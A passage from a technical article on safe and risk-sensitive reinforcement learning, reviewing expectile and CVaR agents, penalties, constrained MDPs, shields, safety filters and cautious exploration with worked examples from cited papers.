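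That ratio also limits how much weight the agent gives a rare disaster. With κ = 0.5, the agent values one of the shortcuts above as if the odds of disaster were 3 to 99 instead of 1 to 99. The resulting value is about −1.97, compared with about −54 in the earlier exponential-utility example. A designer who mainly fears rare disasters would therefore need a κ close to 1.

In *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024) use the same limit to connect expectiles with robust reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for environments that may differ from the one it trained in. An expectile below the mean is the lowest average the agent could get if an adversary could change the probabilities within fixed bounds. Their method, ExpectRL, trains a single critic with the asymmetric error. It did better than a standard pair of critics and was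 more robust than ordinary methods when the environment changed. The same rule can make an agent risk-averse, offset maximisation bias or prepare an agent for unfamiliar conditions, and the best κ for one purpose may be wrong for another.

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested their rule on an artificial share whose price tended to rise, but was more likely to crash the higher it got. At each step, the agent could hold cash or the share, and buying the share incurred a transaction cost. With κ = 0.3, the agent became more reluctant to buy, but made the same decisions when it already owned the share. With κ = 0.8, it also became more willing to sell. With κ = 0.9, it chose the share in only five situations. A worst-case agent never chose the share, because the price could always fall.

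In 10,000 simulated runs for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, all starting from a point where a crash was likely, higher values of κ reduced losses without noticeably changing the distribution of gains. This is only modest evidence about real investing, since the market was artificial and the crashes followed a pattern the agent could learn.

### How this differs from the utility of the whole return

The asymmetric rule applies to the surprise at each step, so it doesn't need the accrued reward. Adding 20 to every possible return raises the value of both routes by 20, and doubling every return doubles both values, so the robot makes the same choice at the fork in either case. An agent with exponential utility also ignores accrued reward, but it becomes more cautious as the stakes grow.

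The rule also avoids the absurd conclusions of Rabin's theorem. With κ = 1/3, a bad surprise counts twice as much as a good one, so an agent with an initial estimate of 0 accepts and refuses the same bets as the person in the earlier example whose losses count double.

A drawback of the asymmetric rule is that the agent's valuation of a gamble depends on when it learns the outcome. Suppose a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.49 and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.5 and no discounting, the agent values the gamble at 2.43 if a single step settles it. If the agent must instead get through two steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success, it values the second step at 4.375 and the whole gamble at only 1.91. Any expected-utility agent would value the two gambles equally, because their distributions of returns are the same. The asymmetric rule values them differently because it follows a nested criterion.

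Neuneier and Mihatsch preferred their rule partly because exponential utility requires a policy that changes over time when the agent discounts future rewards, and because they saw no way to learn it without a model. Recent algorithms for exponential utility have weakened the second objection. One of them, Su and colleagues' undiscounted Q-learning method, also transforms the error z, but with the curve 1 − exp(−λz) instead of two straight lines.

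Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, studied the general case of applying a utility function to z. They showed that this effectively transforms both the rewards and the transition probabilities. With suitable functions, the agents behave much as prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice, predicts that people will. For example, their attitudes to risk differ between gains and losses. This may be useful to a designer who wants an agent to imitate human choices, but it is no reason to think those choices are good.

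### Testing a risk-averse SARSA

Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to SARSA when it chooses actions. In each state, the agent turns its current estimates and its learning targets into two distributions over actions. It then calculates how much each action contributes to the mismatch between them and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − βU(s, a)

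where U is that contribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose is to favour actions with predictable results. Shahrooei and Baheri describe the uncertainty involved as chance in the environment, but an estimate can also differ from its target because the agent hasn't finished learning, so U probably mixes the two.

They compared the method with SARSA and Q-learning over 50 random seeds. In their version of cliff walking, some squares are traps that force the agent down into the cliff. The reward is −49 for a fall, 101 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. The table gives the average return over the last 20 runs, with the average number of failures in brackets.

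| Grid | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.5 (72.7) | 74.6 (61.5) | 88.0 (21.7) |
| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 69.8 (196.9) | 84.3 (77.6) | 89.5 (30.1) |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | −177.1 (523.6) | 42.1 (362.7) | 55.6 (196.5) |

On the first grid, the new method had 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. (The paper's text gives 35% and 30%, which don't match its figures.) Ordinary SARSA failed more often than Q-learning on all three grids, because it struggled to find a good path to the goal. An agent that learns slowly can fall off a cliff more often, even though on-policy learning may make it keep its distance from the edge.

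The risk-averse agent also earned the highest average return on every grid, so the experiment doesn't show it giving up reward for safety. A risk-neutral agent that knew where the traps were would avoid them too. The penalty seems to have helped mainly by guiding the agent away from the traps while it was still learning.

The method did much less for a rover that couldn't see obstacles directly. With good observations, it reduced collisions by about 5%, from 2,806 to 2,663. With poorer observations, it reduced collisions by 1% and lowered the average return from −248 to −264. On a larger map, it made no difference to collisions. When different situations look the same to the agent, it can't reliably tell which actions are unpredictable.

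### Testing expectile and CVaR agents

Luo and Delage set up tasks in which a risk-averse agent should behave visibly differently from a risk-neutral one. Their actor-critic methods use nested criteria, one based on an expectile and the other on CVaR. The expectile critic learns with the same asymmetric weights as Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule. The CVaR critic first learns the threshold for the worst share of outcomes, then estimates the average below it.

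Luo and Delage tested an expectile method and a CVaR method on two tasks, and both learned the risk-averse paths faster than an earlier on-policy expectile method. They used an expectile level of 0.05, which makes bad surprises count 19 times as much as good ones, and a CVaR share of 0.1. In a maze, the shortest path crossed a square with a very noisy reward, and the risk-averse path was a longer one that avoided it. In a cliff task, sideways moves in the row beside the cliff had a 20% chance of ending in a fall, and some squares in the next row had a 10% chance of a slide towards the cliff. The path along that second row had the highest average return, but the risk-averse path stayed further from the cliff.

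Neural-network agents were also tested on two control tasks, with ten random seeds for each. In a lunar landing task, every step in the right half of the screen added random noise to the reward. The expectile agent spent more time in the left half than a risk-neutral agent, and had a better average return in its three worst episodes out of 15. The CVaR agent also favoured the left half but performed slightly worse than the risk-neutral agent. In the other task, balancing a pole on a cart, both cautious agents spent more time away from the noisy region.

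The caution in these control tasks was mild. The expectile levels were 0.3 for landing and 0.4 for balancing. The CVaR share was 0.9 in both tasks, so the CVaR agent ignored only the best 10% of outcomes. With that share, the delivery robot would value its risky route at 6.67 and still take it. An expectile level of 0.4 gives the route a value of 6.09, which also favours taking it, while a level of 0.3 gives a value of 5.

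Both methods performed worse in the control tasks when Luo and Delage made them much more cautious. Luo and Delage suggest that strong risk aversion may have hindered exploration while the agents still knew little about their environment. If so, deliberately giving extra weight to bad results may have strengthened the hot stove effect, because it makes an agent less likely to collect the evidence that would correct its early estimates.

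## Should an unsafe action be penalised, limited or forbidden?

A designer who knows which states are unsafe can subtract a penalty from the return whenever the agent enters one. This suits harms that the designer would accept in exchange for enough reward, such as a flat battery. The designer can also cap the expected harm or its probability, which suits harms that should stay below a stated frequency but departs from maximising expected utility. Blocking risky actions before the agent carries them out gives the strongest protection, provided someone knows beforehand where the actions can lead.

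### How large must a penalty be?

A penalty is a negative reward, so the agent is still maximising expected utility and the usual learning methods still work. But an agent that maximises the average will risk any finite penalty if the gain is large enough or the chance of harm is small enough. If an action gains 1 and the penalty is 1,000, the agent will take the action whenever the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to one in a million, but for an action that gains 1,000 the threshold is 0.1% again.

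Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. By "safe" they mean that no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever state the agent starts from. Their method covers undiscounted tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the run. It uses two properties of the task:

- the diameter D, the largest expected number of steps that a policy can take to end a run;
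- the controllability C, the smallest difference between two policies in their probability of ending safely, measured in the state where they differ most.

If ordinary rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, the reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below both Rmin and

(Rmin − Rmax) × D / C

A less safe policy can gain at most Rmax − Rmin per step for about D steps, and it raises the probability of harm by at least C. If the penalty multiplied by C is greater than the largest possible gain, the less safe policy always has a lower expected return once the penalty is included. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 0, D is 50 and C is 0.02, the penalty has to be above 2,500. If C were one in a million, it would have to be above 50 million.

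The agent still weighs the penalty against reward, but nothing it can gain in that task outweighs the penalty. The same penalty may be too small in another task, whereas the GUBS guarantee holds in every problem. Taken literally, the definition of C gives 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, so the calculation has to leave out such pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is too strong, because an agent whose goal is as close as the hazard may need hardly any penalty.

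Since D and C are hard to measure, their learning algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest value estimates so far. This amounts to assuming that C is 1, which they justify only for deterministic environments. In other environments, accidents lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty. The agent therefore has to enter unsafe states to learn how strongly to avoid them.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested penalties between 0 and 5 on a small grid with a lava square. Small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the run. Two methods that limit expected cost, with the limit set to zero, still had fairly high failure rates, as did an ordinary agent. The agent with the learned penalty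 failed far less often, but it was very cautious and earned a lower return. The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so they suggest scaling the penalty to make it smaller for breaking a vase than for hitting a baby.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a penalty for discounted tasks without chance. In their model, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses L at every step. They assume that an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within H steps. The best policy never takes an unsafe action if

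L > (rmax − rmin) / γᴴ − rmax

An unsafe action can earn at most rmax for H steps before the losses begin, while a safe action lets the agent earn at least rmin forever. The condition makes the worst safe future better than the best unsafe one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss per step, L, must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 23,000 within 1,000 steps.

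The penalties for short delays are small only because outcomes are deterministic. In the two-state example from the first section, the formula would give an L of about 0.11. The penalty in the bad state is 10 per step, about 90 times as much, yet the policy with the highest average return still takes the 1% risk. The penalty would have to be above 11.1 per step to change that, or above about 111 million if the chance of reaching the bad state were one in a billion.

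A real agent also has to predict where its actions lead. Thomas and colleagues prove safety for an agent whose model gives a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent assumes the worst state in the set and takes a safe action whenever it finds one that still looks good enough. Assuming the worst seemed to hinder exploration, so their practical algorithm averages the predictions instead, and the guarantee no longer applies. On simulated robots, the algorithm still earned rewards comparable to those of several model-free safe learning methods, with far fewer safety violations.

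### Limiting expected harm

The usual way to set a limit is a constrained MDP, which has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. The designer can then ask for, say, at most one collision per 100 trips without deciding how many parcels a collision is worth.

Many learning methods turn the limit into a penalty, which they raise when the agent exceeds the limit and lower when it stays below. But the best policy may have to choose at random, which a penalty alone can't make it do. Suppose a delivery robot has a safe route that returns 5 and a risky route that returns 10 on average but causes harm on 2% of trips. If harm may occur on at most 1% of trips, the best policy picks each route with probability one half, for an average return of 7.5. A penalty of 250 for each harmful trip makes the two routes equally good,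 so the agent has no reason to take the risky one exactly half the time. With a higher penalty it always prefers the safe route, and with a lower one it always prefers the risky route.

A cap on average cost also permits different outcomes from a cap on the probability of harm. If expected cost is capped at 1 per trip, the robot could cause a scratch costing 1 on every trip or a disaster costing 1,000 on one trip in 1,000. A 1% cap on the probability of harm rules out both a scratch on every trip and a disaster on 2% of trips, but it treats a scratch and a disaster as equally bad. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, objects that constrained MDPs still permit rare catastrophes in individual runs.

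Discounting future harm can weaken a limit even more. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to cause harm at step 500 would meet a 1% limit on discounted harm.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) limits the undiscounted probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal. The agent can leave an unsafe state and continue, as a robot might after straying into a forbidden area. If the transition probabilities are known, a linear programme can find the optimal policy within the limit. Its unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, counted separately before and after it first enters an unsafe state. Multiplying each count from before the first entry by the probability that the action leads directly to an unsafe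 state, and adding up the results, gives the probability that the agent ever enters one before reaching the goal. If the sum also included later entries, it would give the expected number of entries instead.

When the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, Mazumdar and colleagues add a margin for uncertainty to the risk of each action. This keeps the agent within the limit during learning with high probability, but the agent needs a safe way to behave from the start. Every state close to danger must have an action whose immediate risk is at most the limit divided by the maximum length of a run. With a 1% limit and runs of up to 100 steps, that is 0.01% per step.

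### When every action breaks the limit

If a robot slips towards a staircase, even its safest action may carry a 30% risk of a fall. No policy can then satisfy a 1% limit, so the limit gives the robot no guidance. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) applies the limit in every state. The agent takes the best-performing action that meets the limit or, if none does, the least unsafe one. The method also rules out random choices so that people can explain what the agent does.

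This rule can make learning cycle. In one example, an agent stands between a failure state on its left and another state on its right, from which it may reach the goal or come back. It moves in the direction it chooses 70% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, so going left looks better because it ends the run sooner. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85.

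| Policy the agent currently follows | Estimated risk of going left | Estimated risk of going right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.82 | 0.59 | left |
| left | 0.89 | 0.73 | right |

While its policy is to go right, the agent estimates the risk of going left once and then going right if it comes back. That risk is within the limit, so it switches to going left. But going left every time has a risk of 0.89, which is over the limit, so it switches back, and it keeps alternating between the two policies forever.

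Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by remembering violations. Once going left has broken the limit, the agent rules it out permanently and settles on going right. A poor early estimate could exclude a good action this way, so their algorithm starts with the risk of failure within one step, then considers two steps, and so on, ruling out actions as the horizon grows. The result is stable but can be more cautious than the limit requires.

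### Reaching a goal with a minimum probability

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the agent to have a probability of at least p of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe state. The agent minimises expected cost subject to that requirement. In states where no policy can achieve p, it ignores cost and tries to maximise the probability of success.

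The agent estimates the probability of success by learning a score that is 1 at the goal and −1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere, the score is roughly the discounted average of the scores that can follow. Pan and colleagues prove that a positive score is never higher than the true probability of success, so a policy with a score of at least p meets the requirement.

This bound can be far too low when the goal is distant. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to succeed after 100 steps scores only 0.37. The algorithm therefore divides the score by the average discount over successful runs. This gives a better estimate, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The algorithm provably converges to locally optimal policies for this modified problem, but those policies may not satisfy the original requirement.

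In tests with p set to 0.5 and no random disturbances, the agent succeeded in 78.49% of runs on a navigation task and 88.67% on a task with a fixed-wing aircraft. RC-PPO, an earlier method designed for settings without randomness, reached 62.29% and 73.98% with the same amount of training. On two simulated walking robots with noise added to their actions, Pan and colleagues' method succeeded in about 94% and 80% of runs, with lower costs than the alternatives.

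These rates are well above the required 50%, partly because the algorithm is designed to avoid cutting cost in ways that make success less likely. This makes p a poor guide to how often the agent will succeed. With p = 0, the hopping robot barely moved, because standing still incurred little cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates with a moderate increase in cost. From 0.8 to 1, the cost rose sharply but the success rate improved little.

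### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. A 1% cap on the probability of harm tests this claim well. The table shows what happens if a coin toss decides whether the robot makes its trip or stays at home, where it earns 0 and causes no harm.

| Option | Average return | Probability of harm | Within a 1% cap? |
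|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Risky route | 10 | 2% | no |
| Half a chance of the safe route, otherwise home | 2.5 | 0 | yes |
| Half a chance of the risky route, otherwise home | 5 | 1% | yes |

Under the cap, the safe route is better than the risky one. But if a fair coin toss decides whether the agent takes its chosen route or stays at home, both routes meet the cap and the risky one is better. This reversal violates the independence axiom. No penalty can produce it, because the risky route is better in both comparisons if the penalty is below 250 and worse in both if it is above 250.

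The cap also breaks the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the options are a sure 5, a sure 4 and certain harm with a return of 0. A mixture with a 99% chance of the 5 and a 1% chance of harm averages 4.95 and meets the 1% cap, so it is better than the sure 4. With any higher chance of harm, the mixture breaks the cap and is worse than the sure 4. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as the sure 4.

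*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition about time. Without discounting, the fifth condition means that if two futures are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them begins with a given extra step. The paper also uses a small environment to show that constrained MDPs can violate two of the four axioms, independence and continuity.

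A reward can still express a goal that satisfies only the first four axioms, but it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far, just as a utility of the return requires keeping track of the accrued reward. The cap, however, violates independence, so no reward can rank all policies as the cap does, even if it depends on the entire history.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude from their penalty that a single reward is enough to solve tasks safely. This is reasonable if safety means the lowest possible risk, as they define it, and the tasks meet their assumptions. Their penalty doesn't help a designer who would accept a 1% risk for a better return but not a 2% risk.

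A defender of the reward hypothesis could answer that such a designer is inconsistent. Before the coin toss, the plan to take the risky route has a 1% chance of harm, which the cap allows. Once the toss has sent the robot out, the same route has a 2% chance of harm, and a robot that reapplies the cap will abandon its plan. Applying the same cap in every state does cause this problem, but the robot can keep to its plan if it applies the 1% cap to the run as a whole and tracks how much risk it may still take.

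### How a shield limits risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that keeps such a budget. They begin by calculating β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

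Ordinary dynamic programming starts with β at 0 in the safe states and works upwards, so stopping early would underestimate the danger. The shield therefore relies on an upper bound, which other methods provide.

The shield then adds a safety level to the state, which is the largest probability of harm still allowed from there. It starts at the limit for the whole run. Whenever the agent acts, it also chooses a level for each possible next state, subject to two rules:

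- the average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, can't be higher than the current level;
- no state can have a level below its β, because no policy could keep such a promise.

In the coin-toss example, the robot starts with a level of 1%. It can assign a level of 0 to staying at home and 2% to making the trip, which average 1%. If it then makes the trip, its level of 2% allows the risky route. If it had started the trip with a level of 1%, the shield would block that route but would still let the robot take it with probability one half.

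Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and safety level stays within the limit. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. These guarantees cover training too, but the limit applies to each run separately, so with a 1% limit, 1,000 training runs could include about ten accidents.

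To build the shield, the designer must know the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards or the rest of the environment. In a version of Pac-Man, the calculation used the movements of the player and the ghost but not the positions of the coins, and it still covered more than 100,000 states. Assuming that the designer knows even these probabilities is a strong assumption for a robot among people. If the probabilities are wrong, the safety proof no longer applies.

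The researchers tested the shield with limits of 0.1% to 5% on the probability of harm, and the agent met the limit throughout training in every task. In most tasks it learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent. It was much slower in two tasks where the direct route crossed lava, because it had to find a safer route, but it still reached nearly the maximum reward in both. Two methods for constrained MDPs also seemed to learn the limits, but neither earned good rewards in every task.

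### Does filtering cost reward?

Oh and colleagues study a stricter rule, that the probability of failure must be exactly zero. Their perfect safety filter allows an action if it is certain to keep the agent in a viable state, and otherwise replaces it with one that is certain to. They prove that an agent trained and used with this filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails, even if the agent doesn't know the filter exists.

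The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available. An unsafe policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so it can't do better than the best safe one. Learning methods that converge in ordinary discounted problems also converge here, because to the agent the filter is part of the environment.

The proof compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall, so the filter can still lower the agent's return. In the two-state example, the filter would always block "risk", and the agent's return would be 0 instead of an average of 0.917. The proof also requires the agent to start in a viable state and the environment to stay the same. If every action had even a tiny chance of leading to failure, no state would be viable and the filter couldn't exist. A filter that blocks more actions than necessary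 can also remove the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each method. The more reliable filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe condition, such as standing still. With this filter, the car never violated a safety rule while learning either of two tasks. The car committed some violations with the other filter, a neural network that judged safety directly, but fewer than with no filter or with a constrained method. These counts exclude the filters' own earlier training, which relied on a simulator.

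Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered one. In a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a walled area, the agent with the more reliable filter learned much faster and earned more. The researchers suggest that the filter prevented crashes and so left more useful experience to learn from. In the other task, driving to a goal, the filter made little difference to the speed of learning. A filter can speed up learning when unsafe exploration wastes many runs, but it can slow learning down when the safe route is hard to find, as in the lava tasks.

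A designer can also combine a filter with penalties. The proof holds for any bounded reward, so a filter could keep a delivery robot away from staircases while an ordinary penalty discourages it from running its battery flat.

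## How can an agent learn which actions are unsafe without taking them too often?

An agent with no prior knowledge can find out how dangerous an action is only by taking it. To be 95% sure that the risk of harm is below 1%, the agent needs 299 harmless tries, because an action with a 1% risk would get through that many without harm just under 5% of the time. For the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 harmless tries to rule out a risk of one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. If the risk is 5%, the agent will have its first accident after 20 tries on average.

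When an unsafe action does permanent harm, trying it even once may be too often. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap where the agent earns 0 forever. In another environment, the two actions swap roles. No learning algorithm can do well in both environments if it doesn't know which one it is in. An agent that keeps exploring at random eventually enters every trap it comes across. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each run. Neither assumption suits a spaceship or a surgical operation, where the agent needs some knowledge from a source other than its own trial and error.

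### Finding unsafe actions with limited exposure

An agent that can survive accidents can identify the unsafe actions after a limited number of them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) starts with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several machines and each try may cause damage. In the strictest version, any machine that can cause damage is unsafe, and the agent discards a machine the first time it causes damage. This rule never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe machine causes damage at most once.

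A machine that causes damage with probability p lasts 1/p tries on average. Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of tries of unsafe machines, harmful or not. The expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/p over the unsafe machines, however long the agent continues. Suppose two machines out of ten have a 1% risk. The agent tries them 200 times in total on average and suffers damage twice. Finding both takes about 1,400 tries if it picks at random, because most tries go to safe machines. (The paper's simplified formula gives about 1,080 with natural logarithms, which is too low. The inequality behind it holds for logarithms to base 2.)

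However, the agent doesn't know when it has found all the unsafe machines. Unless it knows the lowest risk an unsafe machine can have, a long run without damage may only mean that the remaining risk is tiny.

If a designer tolerates a 10% risk, one accident isn't enough for the agent to discard a machine. The agent can instead compare how well a 10% risk and a lower one, say 5%, explain each machine's results. If it discards a machine once the results are 20 times as likely at 10% as at 5%, it will wrongly discard a machine with a risk of 5% or less at most one time in 20. By the paper's formula, detecting a machine with a risk above 10% takes roughly 150 tries on average. Comparing 10% with 8% raises this to roughly 1,200. The wider gap requires fewer tries, but the test is then unreliable for machines with a risk between 5% and 10%. Demanding less evidence also reduces the number of tries,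 but the agent then discards more safe machines, one of which may be the best.

In an MDP, damage may come several steps after the action that made it possible. The agent therefore keeps a table of unsafe state-action pairs. It marks a pair if the action causes damage or leads to a state where it has already marked every action. The marks are permanent and the agent never tries a marked pair again, so each accident rules out one more pair. With S states and A actions, the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

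(L + 1) × (SA / ρ) × ln(SA + 1)

where L is the longest delay before damage can show and ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero. With 100 states, 4 actions, a delay of 5 and ρ = 0.01, this is about 1.4 million, although Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose. The bound also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on request, which usually requires a simulator.

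They tested the method on a simulated robot in a walled square with an obstacle. The robot first learned the unsafe pairs over 2 million practice runs and then learned to reach a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage they checked, while a robot using ordinary Q-learning reached it in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 training runs. This comparison doesn't count the collisions during the 2 million practice runs.

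### Falling back on a trusted policy

A designer may already have a policy that works reasonably well, called the baseline, along with records of its use. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a new policy from such records without further experiments. Learning then causes no accidents, but the new policy may rely on actions that rarely appear in the records. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB optimises only the remaining choices. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not updating one estimate from another.

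The method is safe in that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline, but if the baseline often enters unsafe states, the new policy may too. The theorem behind the method needs a great deal of data. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. To guarantee any improvement there with 95% confidence, the theorem requires a threshold above 8 million observations of each action in each state. The experiments used thresholds such as 20, so the theorem explains little of their success.

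Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test with 100,000 random sets of records. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but it often produced terrible policies because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared in the records only once or twice. One variant of SPIBB beat the baseline even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs. This variant can take rare actions less often than the baseline but not more often, and the safety theorem doesn't cover it. In 300 runs of a helicopter task, a neural-network version beat the baseline on average at any threshold of 1 or more, and in the average of the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline.

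An exploring agent can hand control to a trusted policy when its next action might be unsafe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which learns a model of the environment and tracks how uncertain each prediction is. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the trusted policy. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it would allow an action with an estimate of 5, but would hand control to the trusted policy if the estimate were 7.

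Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training run. They assume that the trusted policy meets the limit in every version of the environment the agent considers plausible, and that the uncertainty estimates are right. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly to small changes, with known bounds on how sharply it can respond. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a single run can still exceed it. SOOPER was safer and performed better than other methods on standard benchmarks, and the researchers also tested it on real hardware.

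*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) takes the simpler approach of collecting all its experience with a policy that stays inside a known safe set. This policy doesn't need to perform well, but it must be random enough to explore the set. In practice, the method still allows a small probability of entering unsafe states.

### Caution where data are few

The shields in the previous section need to know the transition probabilities that affect safety. An agent can estimate these instead and be more careful where it has little data. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a count of where each action has led, with starting counts that express its initial beliefs. From these counts it estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the standard deviation of that estimate. It allows an action only if

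estimated risk + standard deviation × √(C / (1 − C))

is no higher than a set limit, where C is the required confidence. Suppose the estimated risk is 1% and C is 0.9. With a standard deviation of 3%, the agent treats the risk as 10%. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 0.3%, it treats the risk as 1.9%. C falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state, so eventually only the estimated risk matters. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

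The inequality behind this rule holds for any distribution, but the agent only approximates the mean and standard deviation, so the confidence level is approximate too. Mitta and colleagues tested the rule on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The agent could recognise unsafe states up to two steps away. The table gives averages over ten agents.

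| Initial belief | Risk limit | Runs | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no information | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| no information | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| vague, overestimates slipping | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| ordinary Q-learning | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

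A strict limit worked poorly for an agent with no information. Every action near danger looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random and, if nothing bad happened, kept repeating it. In one state it kept choosing "stay" until it slipped. Raising the limit to 33% made the agent safer and more successful.

At a limit of 1%, the accurate belief led to more accidents than the vague one. An agent with the accurate belief knew that it had only a 1% chance of slipping in any given direction, so it would walk right beside the unsafe states. With the vague belief, it put that chance at 6.25% and kept its distance. The limit covered only the next two steps, so small risks added up over a crossing. A pessimistic belief can therefore prevent accidents, but it can also stop the agent from ever trying the best route. As with the hot stove effect, the agent then never gets the evidence that would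 correct its belief.

### Utility over possible environments

A utility function can also express caution about missing knowledge. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, compare two objectives for an agent that has a probability for each possible environment. If R is the return and E[…] is the average over chance within one environment, the agent can maximise either of these:

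- for caution about chance, the average of E[u(R)] over the environments;
- for caution about ignorance, the average of u(E[R]) over the environments.

In the first section's example with two equally likely worlds, always choosing "risk" was worth 10 in the harmless world and about −6.8 in the dangerous one. Applying exponential utility with a risk parameter of 0.1 to these two values gives a certainty equivalent of about −1.6, so the agent avoids "risk". If it learns that the world is harmless, it will switch to "risk".

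However, the same agent would also choose "risk" if it knew the chance of reaching the bad state to be exactly 1%, because the expected return is then 0.917 and there is no uncertainty about the odds to make the agent cautious. A designer who wants to avoid rare accidents even when their odds are known therefore needs to apply u to the return itself. This is also the only use of u that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms support, because they treat a 50% chance the same way whether it comes from ignorance or from a coin toss.

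Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested both kinds of caution on small problems. In one problem, the agent moved along a chain of states towards a large reward and could fall back to the start. When the environment stayed the same, all the methods learned the same behaviour. When each run took place in a different environment that the agent couldn't identify beforehand, only the method that made the agent cautious about its own ignorance found a good risk-averse policy.

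### Experience from related tasks

An agent may be able to learn about danger in earlier tasks and carry that knowledge into a new one. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) proposed to do this with an agent that tracks its physical state and its beliefs about which task it faces. For each combination, the agent learns the probability that it can stay out of unsafe states forever. Suppose a robot driving fast is certain to stay safe on a dry floor but has an 80% chance of staying safe on an icy one. If the robot thinks the two floors are equally likely, its probability of staying safe is 90%. If a wheel slips and its belief in ice rises to 95%, that probability falls to 81%, even if its position and speed are the same.

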